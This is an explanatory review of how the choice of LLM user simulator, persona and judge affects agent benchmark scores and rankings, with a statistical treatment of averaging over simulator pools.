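# Using several LLM user simulators to evaluate conversational systems

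## Simulated users and the ways of using several

A user simulator is a program that plays the user in a conversation with a chatbot, a customer-service agent or a conversational recommender, so that developers can test the system without recruiting people for every trial. The simulator is usually a large language model (LLM) instructed to behave like a customer with a particular problem. Developers want to measure only the system, but the test result also depends on the simulator. Some researchers therefore run the same tasks with several different simulators, called a simulator pool, and combine or compare the results.

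Developers use simulated users because the older evaluation methods all have limitations, which Balog and Zhai (2024) review in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*. A test collection, which is a fixed set of inputs with stored correct answers, gives repeatable scores but cannot respond to the system. Recruited participants can hold a conversation, but they are expensive, and the experiment cannot be repeated exactly because people learn and tire. Observing live customers gives the most direct measure of quality, but developers have little control over who does what, and a bad system may put those customers off. A simulated user can respond to whatever the system produces, and developers can run it again on later versions. Balog and Zhai define a simulated user as a function that takes the task, the system, a description of the user and the conversation so far, and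 returns the user's next action.

### One simulated conversation

Much of the research on simulated customers uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the retail tasks, the agent works for a shop whose database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy to follow and can read and change the database only through tools, which are functions for actions such as looking up an order or returning an item.

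In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Before the conversation starts, the simulator receives an instruction that the agent never gets. It contains Davis's name and zip code and the two requests, which the simulator should raise together. If the shop will do only one, Davis wants the one that saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes Davis as in debt, sad and very brief.

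That instruction is the core of the simulator's prompt, and the rest is the conversation so far. Each time the agent sends a message, the program adds it to the history and samples a reply from the model, which was GPT-4 in the original version. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the successor benchmark, includes the general rules placed above the task instruction. The simulator should write one message at a time, hold details back until the agent asks, paraphrase the instruction, invent nothing, and emit a stop marker when the customer's goal is met.

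A competent agent next identifies the customer by email address or by name and zip code, as the shop's policy requires. The simulator's instruction contains only the name and zip code. The agent then calls tools to fetch Davis's order and the prices of the other beds and chairs. The simulator receives only the agent's messages, not these calls. The policy permits only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to explain that Davis must choose, and quote savings of $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. The simulator should choose the return. The agent lists the details of the return, waits for a yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and Davis's credit card. The simulator then has nothing left to ask for, so it emits the stop marker.

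A script then scores the run. It compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is the product r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both checks. The agent's success rate is its average reward over tasks and repeated trials. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 does not guarantee that the agent behaved properly, since an agent that issued the return without waiting for the user to say yes would also pass.

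The designers wanted this score not to depend on how the user phrases things, so they reworded each instruction after trial runs until they believed it left only one acceptable outcome. But one of the runs they print shows that the simulator can still decide the score. A customer called Mei Kovacs wants to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent offers two lamps with AC adapters, one with low brightness and one with the same medium brightness as the current lamp. The simulator picks the medium one, and the run fails. Yao and colleagues reasonably class this as the agent's failure, since the agent should not have offered that lamp. But they also list it among the limitations of the simulated user, which approved the lamp without checking it. If another simulator had picked the dimmer lamp, the same offer would very probably have led to a pass.

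Barres and colleagues extended the scheme to telephone support, where the customer has to act as well as talk. In their telecom tasks, the simulated user has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, and can switch off airplane mode or reseat the SIM card when the agent asks. The script checks the state of the phone at the end. Since the simulator's reports come from the phone's actual state, the model has less to make up. Annotators found simulator errors in 47% of the airline conversations they read, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Critical errors, which made the task impossible to complete, occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% respectively. These counts mostly measure how well the simulator follows its instructions, and one that follows them perfectly may still behave unlike a real customer.

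Both test beds are now dated. Barres and colleagues reported telecom success rates between 34% and about 50% for models of early 2025, while LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a public leaderboard, has since listed several models at about 99%. Agents could not score that high if the simulator ruined 6% of conversations, so the 2025 error count (three conversations in fifty) presumably does not hold for the simulators used in those tests. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, another leaderboard, flags 24 of the 50 original airline tasks for faults such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. An incorrect key distorts the success rate whoever plays the customer, but an ambiguous description does more harm to a comparison of simulators, because two simulators may interpret it differently and the fault then looks like an effect of the simulator. In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench,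 which, according to the company's announcement, corrects existing tasks and adds tests of voice conversation and of searching company documents. Newer benchmarks from other developers, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), keep the same loop of simulated customer, agent and tools.

A conversational recommender has no order to change, so it is tested differently. *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) presents a toolkit in which the simulator starts from an information need with three parts. In the paper's example, the constraints are pop music by Pharrell Williams, the request is the year of release, and the target is the song *Happy*. When the recommender asks about genre, the simulator answers that it likes pop. When the recommender proposes a song, the simulator assesses it against the user's preferences, accepts or criticises it, and may ask for the year. A stored profile supplies any preferences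 that the information need doesn't specify. There is no database to compare at the end, so the evaluation uses measures such as the success rate, the number of turns and ratings of the conversation.

### Producing turns and giving ratings

A simulator can produce the user's turns, and it can also evaluate the system afterwards, like a customer filling in a survey. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two roles in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Their survey covers, among other things, whether the task succeeded, how efficient the agent was and whether the user would use the agent again. They warn that a simulator may resemble people in one role but differ from them in the other.

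A judge is a language model that scores a finished conversation in which it took no part. The judge in Bernard and Balog's toolkit scores the relevance of the recommendations, communication style, fluency, conversational flow and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. τ-bench needs neither a judge nor a rating from the simulator, because its script does the scoring. An earlier review of recommender testing, *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025), finds that some studies use the simulator's own feedback and others score the dialogues separately.

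A swap experiment measures a simulator's effect on a result by changing only the simulator and keeping the system, tasks and scoring fixed. If the simulator also scores the conversation, replacing it changes both the conversation and the scoring, so it is unclear which change affected the score. A panel of judges can't substitute for a pool of simulators, because judges can correct one another's reading of a conversation but can't change how the simulated customer behaved in it.

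### From rules to language models

User simulation is older than language models. Researchers used it mainly to train spoken dialogue systems, and at first wrote the simulated user's behaviour by hand. *MUSE* (2026) describes how the methods developed from there. The best-known rule-based design, the agenda-based simulator, dates from 2007. Its rules were laborious to write and hard to adapt to new subjects, so in the following decade researchers trained simulators on recorded dialogues. LLMs could then produce a passable simulated user from a written prompt alone. Critics objected that a model trained to be a helpful assistant differs fundamentally from the people it assists, and several groups have since trained language models specifically to behave like users.

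An agenda-based simulator picks its next move from a stack of things the user still wants to do. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (Zhang and Balog, 2020) describes a version for film recommenders. The simulator takes the action on top of the stack, such as asking for similar films, and checks whether the system's reply is of a suitable kind. If it is, the simulator removes the action from the stack. If not, it puts a replacement action with the same goal on top and tries again. The conversation ends when the stack is empty. A developer can see why the simulator made each move, but someone has to specify which replies count as suitable, and in this version the simulator's sentences come from templates.

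A prompted simulator is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a user, like the one in τ-bench. Bernard and Balog include two in their toolkit. One uses a single prompt with the task description, the information need and the conversation so far. The other differs only in that it first asks the model separately whether the user would continue, and then generates a reply.

A trained simulator may receive much the same input, but its developers have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to write like users. *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes one that works from a goal in plain language, such as finding a cheap Indian restaurant in the centre and booking a table for two. Such models are still a minority in evaluation research. Zhou and colleagues compare 31 simulators, of which 27 are general-purpose models and four are specialised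 ones. The types can also be combined. The agenda-based simulator in *UserSimCRS v2* can use an LLM to interpret the system's messages and phrase its own, while the agenda still determines its actions.

### Three meanings of "several"

Papers that use several simulators mean different things by it. In the simplest case, several language models play the same user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet and Kimi-K2-Thinking each play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o was always the agent, and its success rate changed with the model playing the customer. Given the same text, the models can differ, for example, in how much they reveal at once, how closely they follow the instruction and how carefully they check an offer. The task and the customer's goal stay the same, as does anything the models have in common,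 which may be a lot if they are all general-purpose assistants.

Other work keeps one model and varies the persona, a description of the user included in the prompt. Barres and colleagues wrote two personas for the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and copes well with ordinary phone functions. The other is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, finds step-by-step instructions confusing and worries that a reboot will delete photos. Personas vary the kind of customer described, but the same model writes every turn, so its habits appear with every persona. Barres and colleagues also gave each task only one persona, or none, at random. The personas would form a pool in the sense used here only if every persona attempted every task.

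The third option is to combine simulators with different designs, for example by giving the agenda-based, single-prompt and dual-prompt simulators of *UserSimCRS v2* the same information need. These designs differ in how they decide what the user does next and when the user gives up. However, the same LLM can phrase the sentences in all three, so the pool may be less varied than it appears.

Repeated runs of one simulator average out random variation in sampling but not the simulator's habits, so they are no substitute for a pool of different simulators. Yao and colleagues, for example, ran each task at least three times and sampled the user's messages at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the wording vary between runs. A pool also costs more, because each simulator produces its own conversations and the agent has to run again for each. In 2024, one attempt at a retail task cost about $0.38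 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulator, so using four simulators at that price would have raised the total from $0.61 to $2.44. A year later, Barres and colleagues paid about $0.15 per task for the agent and simulator together.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether that expense is worthwhile depends on whether results change when only the simulator changes, and whether pooling simulators brings the results closer to those obtained with people. Seshadri and colleagues treat the sensitivity of results to the simulator as robustness and their agreement with human results as validity, and note that evaluations typically rely on a single user model. Even if results do change with the simulator, pooling may not bring them closer to the human result, because simulators can disagree with each other and still all be too high or all be too low.

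A simulator can be "closer" to real users in more than one sense. Bernard and Balog (2024) argue in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that a simulator for training a system should behave as much like real users as possible, whereas one for evaluation should predict how well the system will do with them. In their experiment, improving a simulator on one of these aims did not necessarily improve it on the other. A developer may need to predict a level, such as an agent's success rate with real customers, or only a contrast, the difference between two agents. A simulator that overestimates both agents' success rates by ten points gets the levels wrong but the contrast right. Zhang and Balog require only the right order: if system A does worse than system B with people, it should also do worse with the simulator.

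The gap between simulated and human results has two parts. Simulator-specific error differs from one simulator to the next, so averaging across a pool of simulators can remove some of it. Shared error affects the whole pool and remains after averaging. For example, if every simulator is more cooperative than real customers, and that makes the agent's work easier, the agent's average score will be too high however many such simulators the developers add.

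## Experiments that change only the simulated user

### One agent and four simulated customers

Seshadri and colleagues ran the most direct swap experiment on τ-bench. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and had it attempt all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. It passed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with a second copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The range is 8.9 percentage points, or about ten tasks per run.

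Some of that difference is chance, since the same agent and customer rarely have the same conversation twice. The standard deviation across the three runs was 1.2 points with GPT-4o as the customer, 1.9 with Kimi-K2-Thinking, 3.3 with Sonnet 3.7 and 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5. A rough analysis of variance suggests that averages this far apart would occur only a few times in a hundred if the choice of customer made no difference. But most of the evidence that the choice matters comes from Sonnet 4.5. The other three averages are within 4.3 points of each other, and three runs each are too few to distinguish them.

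Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen τ-bench's tasks in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The benchmark appeared in June 2024, a month after GPT-4o, so this is possible for all three newer models. A simulator that had learned the tasks could help the agent, for instance by choosing the product that the answer key expects. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't easily separate this from the other obvious explanation, that Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable model. Being newer than the benchmark is not enough to raise the score, because Sonnet 3.7 is also newer and produced the lowest one. Under either explanation, the agent's score changed because of the simulator, but the difference matters to anyone choosing one, since a simulated customer who reads offers carefully may be useful and one who has memorised the answers is not.

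Seshadri and colleagues also noticed that the score varied least from run to run when GPT-4o played both sides, and they suggest that similar agent and user models may give steadier results. Three runs give a very poor estimate of variation, so their suggestion is only a hypothesis.

A larger limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that the experiment tested only one agent. It therefore shows that changing the simulated user changed that agent's measured performance, but not whether it would change the differences between agents.

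### Recommenders that change places

In the case study that accompanies their toolkit, Bernard and Balog paired each of five film recommenders with each of three simulators (agenda-based, single-prompt and dual-prompt) and generated 100 dialogues per pair. Four of the recommenders come from CRS Arena, a platform where people compare such systems, and the fifth is IAI MovieBot. Bernard and Balog repeated the comparison with simulators built from three different collections of dialogues: conversations with IAI MovieBot and two standard research datasets, INSPIRED and ReDial.

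The table gives average user satisfaction on a five-point scale for two of the simulators. The name in brackets after a recommender is the dataset used for that version.

| Recommender | MovieBot data, agenda-based | MovieBot data, single-prompt | INSPIRED data, agenda-based | INSPIRED data, single-prompt | ReDial data, agenda-based | ReDial data, single-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARCOR (OpenDialKG) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
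| BARCOR (ReDial) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| KBRD (ReDial) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| UniCRS (OpenDialKG) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| IAI MovieBot | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

With the INSPIRED data, the agenda-based and single-prompt simulators produce opposite rankings, apart from ties. IAI MovieBot is last with the agenda-based simulator and first with the single-prompt one. With the ReDial data, the first version of BARCOR leads with the agenda-based simulator and ties for last with the single-prompt one. With the MovieBot data, IAI MovieBot is last with both of these simulators but first with the dual-prompt one, with a score of 2.5. Its move from last to first is surprising because the single-prompt and dual-prompt simulators differ only in how they decide whether to continue the conversation.

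Many of these changes in rank are too small to mean much. The scores within a cell typically have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8, so an average over 100 dialogues has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.08, and a difference of 0.1 between two recommenders could easily be chance. But IAI MovieBot, with the INSPIRED data, trails the next system by half a point under the agenda-based simulator, and that deficit disappears under the single-prompt simulator. The choice of simulator therefore affects how at least one system compares with the others, while the order of the other four depends mostly on small gaps between scores of about 2.

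Simulators can also rank systems in the same order but give them different scores. When Bernard and Balog scored the relevance of recommendations using the ReDial data, all three simulators ranked IAI MovieBot first. Its average score was 4.7 with the agenda-based simulator but 2.4 and 2.8 with the prompted ones, so a developer would call the first result excellent and the other two mediocre.

Satisfaction has no equivalent of τ-bench's database check, so changing the simulator may change the scoring as well as the conversation. If one simulator thanks the recommender for a poor suggestion and another complains, the ratings may differ even though the recommender did equally badly both times.

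### Rankings that held

Two later studies found stable rankings. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a procedure companies use to choose which version of an agent to release. Simulated customers talk to each candidate, a judge scores the transcripts, and the company picks the candidate with the higher score. The Amazon researchers compared the judge's scores with the reward in τ²-bench, which depends mainly on the final state of the database. They also changed the model playing the customer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4 on two sets of agents.

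The first set was twelve versions of a single agent. Eight worked normally, and Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately impaired the other four, for example by cutting off each reply after 96 tokens or ending the conversation after six steps. Every version was tested on the same retail tasks with the same six customer personas, for a total of 216 conversations per simulator. Mean reward was 0.32 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. Both figures are low partly because the impaired versions hardly ever succeeded. If the conversations were independent, the drop of 0.11 would be about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. It is also a little larger than the widest gap in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment.

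The second set contained 25 agents built from 14 models by six providers, with most models run at two temperature settings. Bodhwani and colleagues measured how closely the judge's ranking of the agents matched their ranking by reward, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the correlation was 0.94 overall and 0.95 on retail tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the customer, they ran only the retail tasks, and the correlation was 0.93.

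Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that swapping the simulator preserved the order of the agents, but their correlations don't directly test this. Each correlation compares the judge's scores with the reward within one simulator, so together they show that the judge's scores matched the reward about equally well under both. Two agents could change places between simulators in both the reward and the judge's scores, and both correlations would stay high. A direct test would correlate the agents' rewards under Sonnet 4.5 with their rewards under GPT-5.4. That correlation is probably high too, because the agents' rewards range from 0.28 to 0.87 and a simulator would have to behave very strangely to reverse differences that large.

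The same caution applies to the paper's result on close pairs. When two agents' rewards differed by less than 0.1, the judge preferred the worse one in 31% of cases, against 0.9% for pairs further apart. Because the simulator was held fixed, these figures measure the judge's errors and not how often a new simulator would reverse a close pair. However, one cause of those errors would also affect comparisons made with a new simulator. Most agents' rewards have a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04, so the difference between two agents is uncertain by about 0.05, and a second run with any simulated customer could easily reverse a true gap of a few hundredths. Pairs that differ by less than 0.1 make up 55% of all pairs in the top half of the list, where developers most need an answer.

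The best agent on the list has a reward of 0.87 and the sixth-best 0.78. If two developers each tested one agent and used different simulated customers, a nine-point shift like the one Seshadri and colleagues found could account for the whole gap between first and sixth place. Rankings are safer when every agent is tested with the same simulator, because any effect it has on all of them equally cancels out.

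### Separating the judge from the simulator

The other study with stable rankings makes it possible to roughly separate simulator effects from judge effects. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at PayPal for agents that handle shopping and account requests. Language models play the user and the tools, another tracks what the account should now contain in place of a real database, and a judge decides whether the agent reached the user's goal. Chuang and colleagues ran five agents through 51 test scenarios, ten times each, then repeated the comparison with other models in the supporting roles.

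| Agent | GPT-5 simulators, GPT-5 judge | GPT-5 simulators, Gemini judge | Gemini simulators, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The five agents rank in the same order in all three set-ups, but their scores differ considerably. When the judge changes from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, between the first and second columns, every agent loses between 5 and 12 points. When Gemini also takes over the simulated roles, between the second and third columns, every agent gains between 5 and 11 points. The two effects largely cancel, so GPT-5 scores 85.8% in the all-GPT-5 set-up and 86.6% in the all-Gemini one. Someone who compared only those two set-ups might conclude that the simulator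 hardly matters.

This experiment still changed more than the user, because the model that simulated the customer also simulated the tools and tracked the state of the account. A change in any of these could have raised the scores.

The gaps between agents also changed, but their order did not. The fine-tuned Qwen model led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points in the first set-up, 6.1 in the second and 9.4 in the third. There is no sign that Gemini's simulators favoured Gemini as an agent, since it gained less than any other agent when they were introduced. Judges are known to show this kind of bias. In the 25-agent comparison by Bodhwani and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and its margin over GPT-5.5 was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents (on a seven-point scale). A developer who uses one model as both customer and judge could easily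 mistake such a bias for an effect of the simulator.

A scoring script can introduce an error much larger than any simulator effect described so far. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) analysed 4,320 τ-bench conversations, which combined six simulators, four agents, 30 retail tasks and two customer languages, with three repetitions. The benchmark's reward function finds the correct final state by running the reference solution in the agent's own database, and it does not undo the changes. This is harmless in the benchmark's own program, which uses the first reward calculated. However, Chen's program scored each conversation again after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution regardless of what the agent had done.

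The faulty scores gave an overall success rate of 94.3%. After Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. Each agent's score dropped by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent came first. A scorer that passes almost everything would also hide most differences between simulators, so a swap experiment that used it would have made the simulators appear to agree.

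With the corrected scores, Chen found no clear difference in overall success between customers who wrote in English and those who wrote in Chinese. But the customer's language changed one agent's rate of conversation breakdowns by a factor of two to ten. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that two simulators test an agent in the same way.

### Changing the persona

A persona changes the customer's behaviour without changing the model that simulates it. The six personas in *GAUGE* varied how cooperative, patient and assertive the customer was and kept the facts of each task fixed. Compared with the benchmark's default customer, they reduced the mean reward of the twelve test versions from 0.47 to 0.27, a larger drop than Bodhwani and colleagues got by moving to another provider's model. The versions still stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and every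 crippled version remained below every working one. Agents earned the same reward, 0.38, with the anxious customers and the sceptical ones, but the judges' satisfaction ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of seven.

Chuang and colleagues counted how often the simulated user was at fault under three personas. The "power user" states every requirement at the start, the "ambiguous user" leaves out key information until asked, and the "confused user" needs guidance and may misunderstand the reply. The judge blamed the user for a failed conversation in 3.55% of cases with the power user, 5.14% with the confused user and 5.50% with the ambiguous user. Statements that contradicted the user's own instructions or facts also rose, from 0.67% with the power user to 1.87% with the confused user and 2.75% with the ambiguous user.

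Chuang and colleagues use the power user by default, so that most failures come from the agent rather than the simulated user. This allows a cleaner comparison between agents, but the published ranking reflects their performance with unusually well-organised customers. The error rates don't show whether the same agent would rank first with confused customers.

### Published scores under two customers

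*GAUGE* and the PayPal benchmark suggest that changing the simulator changes systems' scores but not their broad rankings. The main counterexample is in NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on a Korean language model. NAVER tested its model and two larger ones on τ²-bench, first with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer and then with GPT-5.1.

| Tasks | Simulated customer | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B |
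|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 64 | 36.8 |
| Airline | GPT-5.1 | 58.0 | 64 | 41.6 |
| Retail | GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 51.4 |
| Retail | GPT-5.1 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 58.4 |
| Telecom | GPT-4.1 | 65.1 | 80.9 | 20.5 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.1 | 92.3 | 81.2 | 24.2 |

GPT-5.1 outperforms HyperCLOVA on the airline and retail tasks with both simulated customers. On the telecom tasks, HyperCLOVA is 15.8 points behind GPT-5.1 with the first customer and 11.1 points ahead with the second. The accompanying text says only that HyperCLOVA underperforms GPT-5.1 and doesn't mention this exception.

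These figures have no error bars. Two of the three agents kept exactly the same airline score when the customer changed, which could be a coincidence, or NAVER may have carried the earlier scores over. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the telecom result, because HyperCLOVA's score rose by 27 points. If nothing else changed between the two sets of runs, the choice of customer decided which agent came first.

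The simulated telecom customer also operates the mock phone, so a more capable simulator might carry out instructions that a weaker one gets wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1's own score as an agent hardly changed. HyperCLOVA may give instructions that GPT-4.1 tends to mishandle and GPT-5.1 does not, but confirming this would require reading the transcripts.

Changing the simulated customer changed the gaps between agents' scores even where their ranking stayed the same. On the retail tasks, it lowered two agents' scores by about 4.5 points and raised the third's by 7, so HyperCLOVA's lead over Qwen3-235B shrank from 20.2 points to 8.8. If the change had simply made the tasks easier or harder for every agent, all three scores would have moved in the same direction.

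Broad rankings usually stay the same when the simulator changes. Qwen3-235B came last in all six of NAVER's comparisons, and the five agents in the PayPal benchmark always kept the same order. Close comparisons are less reliable, as the recommender results show. But a large gap doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, since the telecom reversal began with a gap of nearly 16 points. It also matters whether the simulator affects the two agents differently, which a developer can't tell from using only one simulator.

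### A trained simulator

All the language-model customers in the agent comparisons above were prompted simulators. A simulator trained on real users' messages produced a larger change than most of those swaps. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 344,000 conversations between real people and ChatGPT to predict what the person would write next, given a general description of that person's aim. They started from a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, is much smaller than the models that usually play the customer.

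Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 tasks, a mix of mathematical word problems and short Python programs. UserLM-8b had ten conversations about each task. The assistant's average score was 73.2 with GPT-4o-mini as the user, 74.6 with GPT-4o and 57.4 with UserLM-8b. The scores with the two prompted simulators differ by only 1.4 points, but the score with the trained simulator is about 16 points below the lower of them. A developer who had run only the two prompted simulators would have seen similar scores and had no indication that another kind of simulator could produce such a different result.

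The lower score has several possible causes. UserLM-8b rephrases its requests more freely and varies its pace more, with conversations averaging from 2.1 to 6.7 turns, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 for GPT-4o. It also changes the content of the task. It passed on about 76% of the necessary information, compared with roughly 85% for the prompted simulators, so the assistant was missing more of the facts it needed. It also made demands that were not in the task, such as giving a function a particular name or avoiding Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions, at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

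Naous and colleagues interpret the drop as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. This has some support, because UserLM-8b's messages resemble real users' messages more closely than GPT-4o's do on several measures, and real users also forget details and add requirements. But no people attempted the 65 tasks, so the experiment did not test whether they do this as often as UserLM-8b or whether an assistant then fails as often. Naous and colleagues also had to add filters to suppress noise that they attribute to UserLM-8b's small size, so some of the remaining difficulty may come from faults that a human user would not have.

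### What a swap cannot decide

If GPT-4o scores 74.6 with one simulated user and 57.4 with another, at least one of those figures is wrong as a prediction of its score with real users. Both may be wrong, and the experiment can't show which. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, even if real customers are difficult, because a simulator can lower the score either by being realistically vague or by losing track of its own task. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. For the same reason, the 75.9% that Seshadri and colleagues obtained with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user could come from the best or the worst imitation of a customer among the four models.

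Agreement between simulators is also hard to interpret, because swapping one simulator for another reveals errors specific to one simulator but not errors they share. Measuring shared error requires people to attempt the same tasks with the same agent, as in the studies by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues.

A developer can learn something useful from swapping the simulated user, even without human data. If agent A beats agent B with one simulated customer and loses with another, as happened on NAVER's telecom tasks, the choice of agent depends on an unchecked assumption about customers. Running one more set of simulated conversations is far cheaper than a study with people, and it shows which comparisons most need a human study.

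## What averaging over simulators can and cannot remove

Averaging the results of several simulators helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Chen treats the user simulator as part of the measuring apparatus, and the same statistics apply as for any set of instruments. Averaging reduces random errors that are independent across simulators, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, and neither does adding another simulator with the same bias.

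### The error of an average

Suppose an agent succeeds with real customers H percent of the time. With simulator s in their place, the measured rate is

X_s = H + b + d_s

where b is the shared error in percentage points and d_s is the simulator-specific error. Over all the simulators that the developer might have picked, the specific errors average zero and have variance σ². Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, makes a similar split for language models that answer opinion surveys in place of people.

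With K simulators, the error of the average is b + m, where m is the mean of the K specific errors. Its square is b² + 2bm + m². The middle term is zero on average, because the specific errors are. If the developer draws the simulators independently, m² is σ²/K on average, so

expected squared error = b² + σ²/K

The square root of this is a typical error in percentage points. The table shows it for two invented cases that differ only in the size of the shared error.

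| Number of simulators | Typical error if b = 2 and σ = 4 | Typical error if b = 10 and σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Averaging over four simulators removes more than a third of the typical error when the error they share is small, but only about a twentieth when it is large. In the latter case, the developer pays for four sets of conversations and learns almost nothing more about real customers than one set would have shown.

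Developers choose simulators from the models they have access to rather than sampling them at random from a population, so which errors count as shared depends on that choice. If every candidate is a prompted general-purpose assistant, any excess politeness they have in common is part of b. Adding a trained simulator such as UserLM-8b, which lacks some of those habits, turns part of that shared error into specific error, which averaging can reduce. It may also add faults of its own. Still, a pool that mixes designs may reduce errors that a pool of assistants cannot, however large it is.

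### Simulators from one family

Models from one company often share training data and methods, so their specific errors tend to point the same way. If ρ is the average correlation between two simulators' specific errors, the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K instead of σ²/K. That is the variance that a smaller number of independent simulators would give, namely

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

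*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) established this kind of equivalence for information sources in general. As K grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

If specific errors in the first invented case have a correlation of 0.5 within a family and zero between families, four simulators from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. They would lower the typical error only from 4.5 to 3.7. Two simulators from each of two families would lower it to 3.2, and one from each of four families would lower it to 2.8.

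In practice, errors are correlated across model families, at least when language models do jobs other than simulating users. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations checked labels for online shopping. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and that the first five judges supplied 90% of that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, which made the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

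These correlations are based on each model's errors relative to the truth over many items, so they include mistakes that all the models make on the same item. The formula above already counts these mistakes in b, so a developer who used 0.77 for ρ and then added b would count them twice. The figures are best read as a warning that shared error may be large even in a pool of models from several companies. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures.

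Trained simulators can be related in a less visible way, because two with different names may start from the same open model. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in *AI Cartography*. Many entries on a public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

### More conversations or more simulators

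Chance variation between runs adds to the error, and it can be large even without a simulated user: *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that a coding agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run the researchers picked. If one conversation has a chance variance of τ², and the developer divides N conversations equally among K simulators, the formula becomes

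expected squared error = b² + σ²/K + τ²/N

Running more conversations with one simulator shrinks only the last term. Splitting a fixed number of conversations among several simulators shrinks the middle term and does not change the last one.

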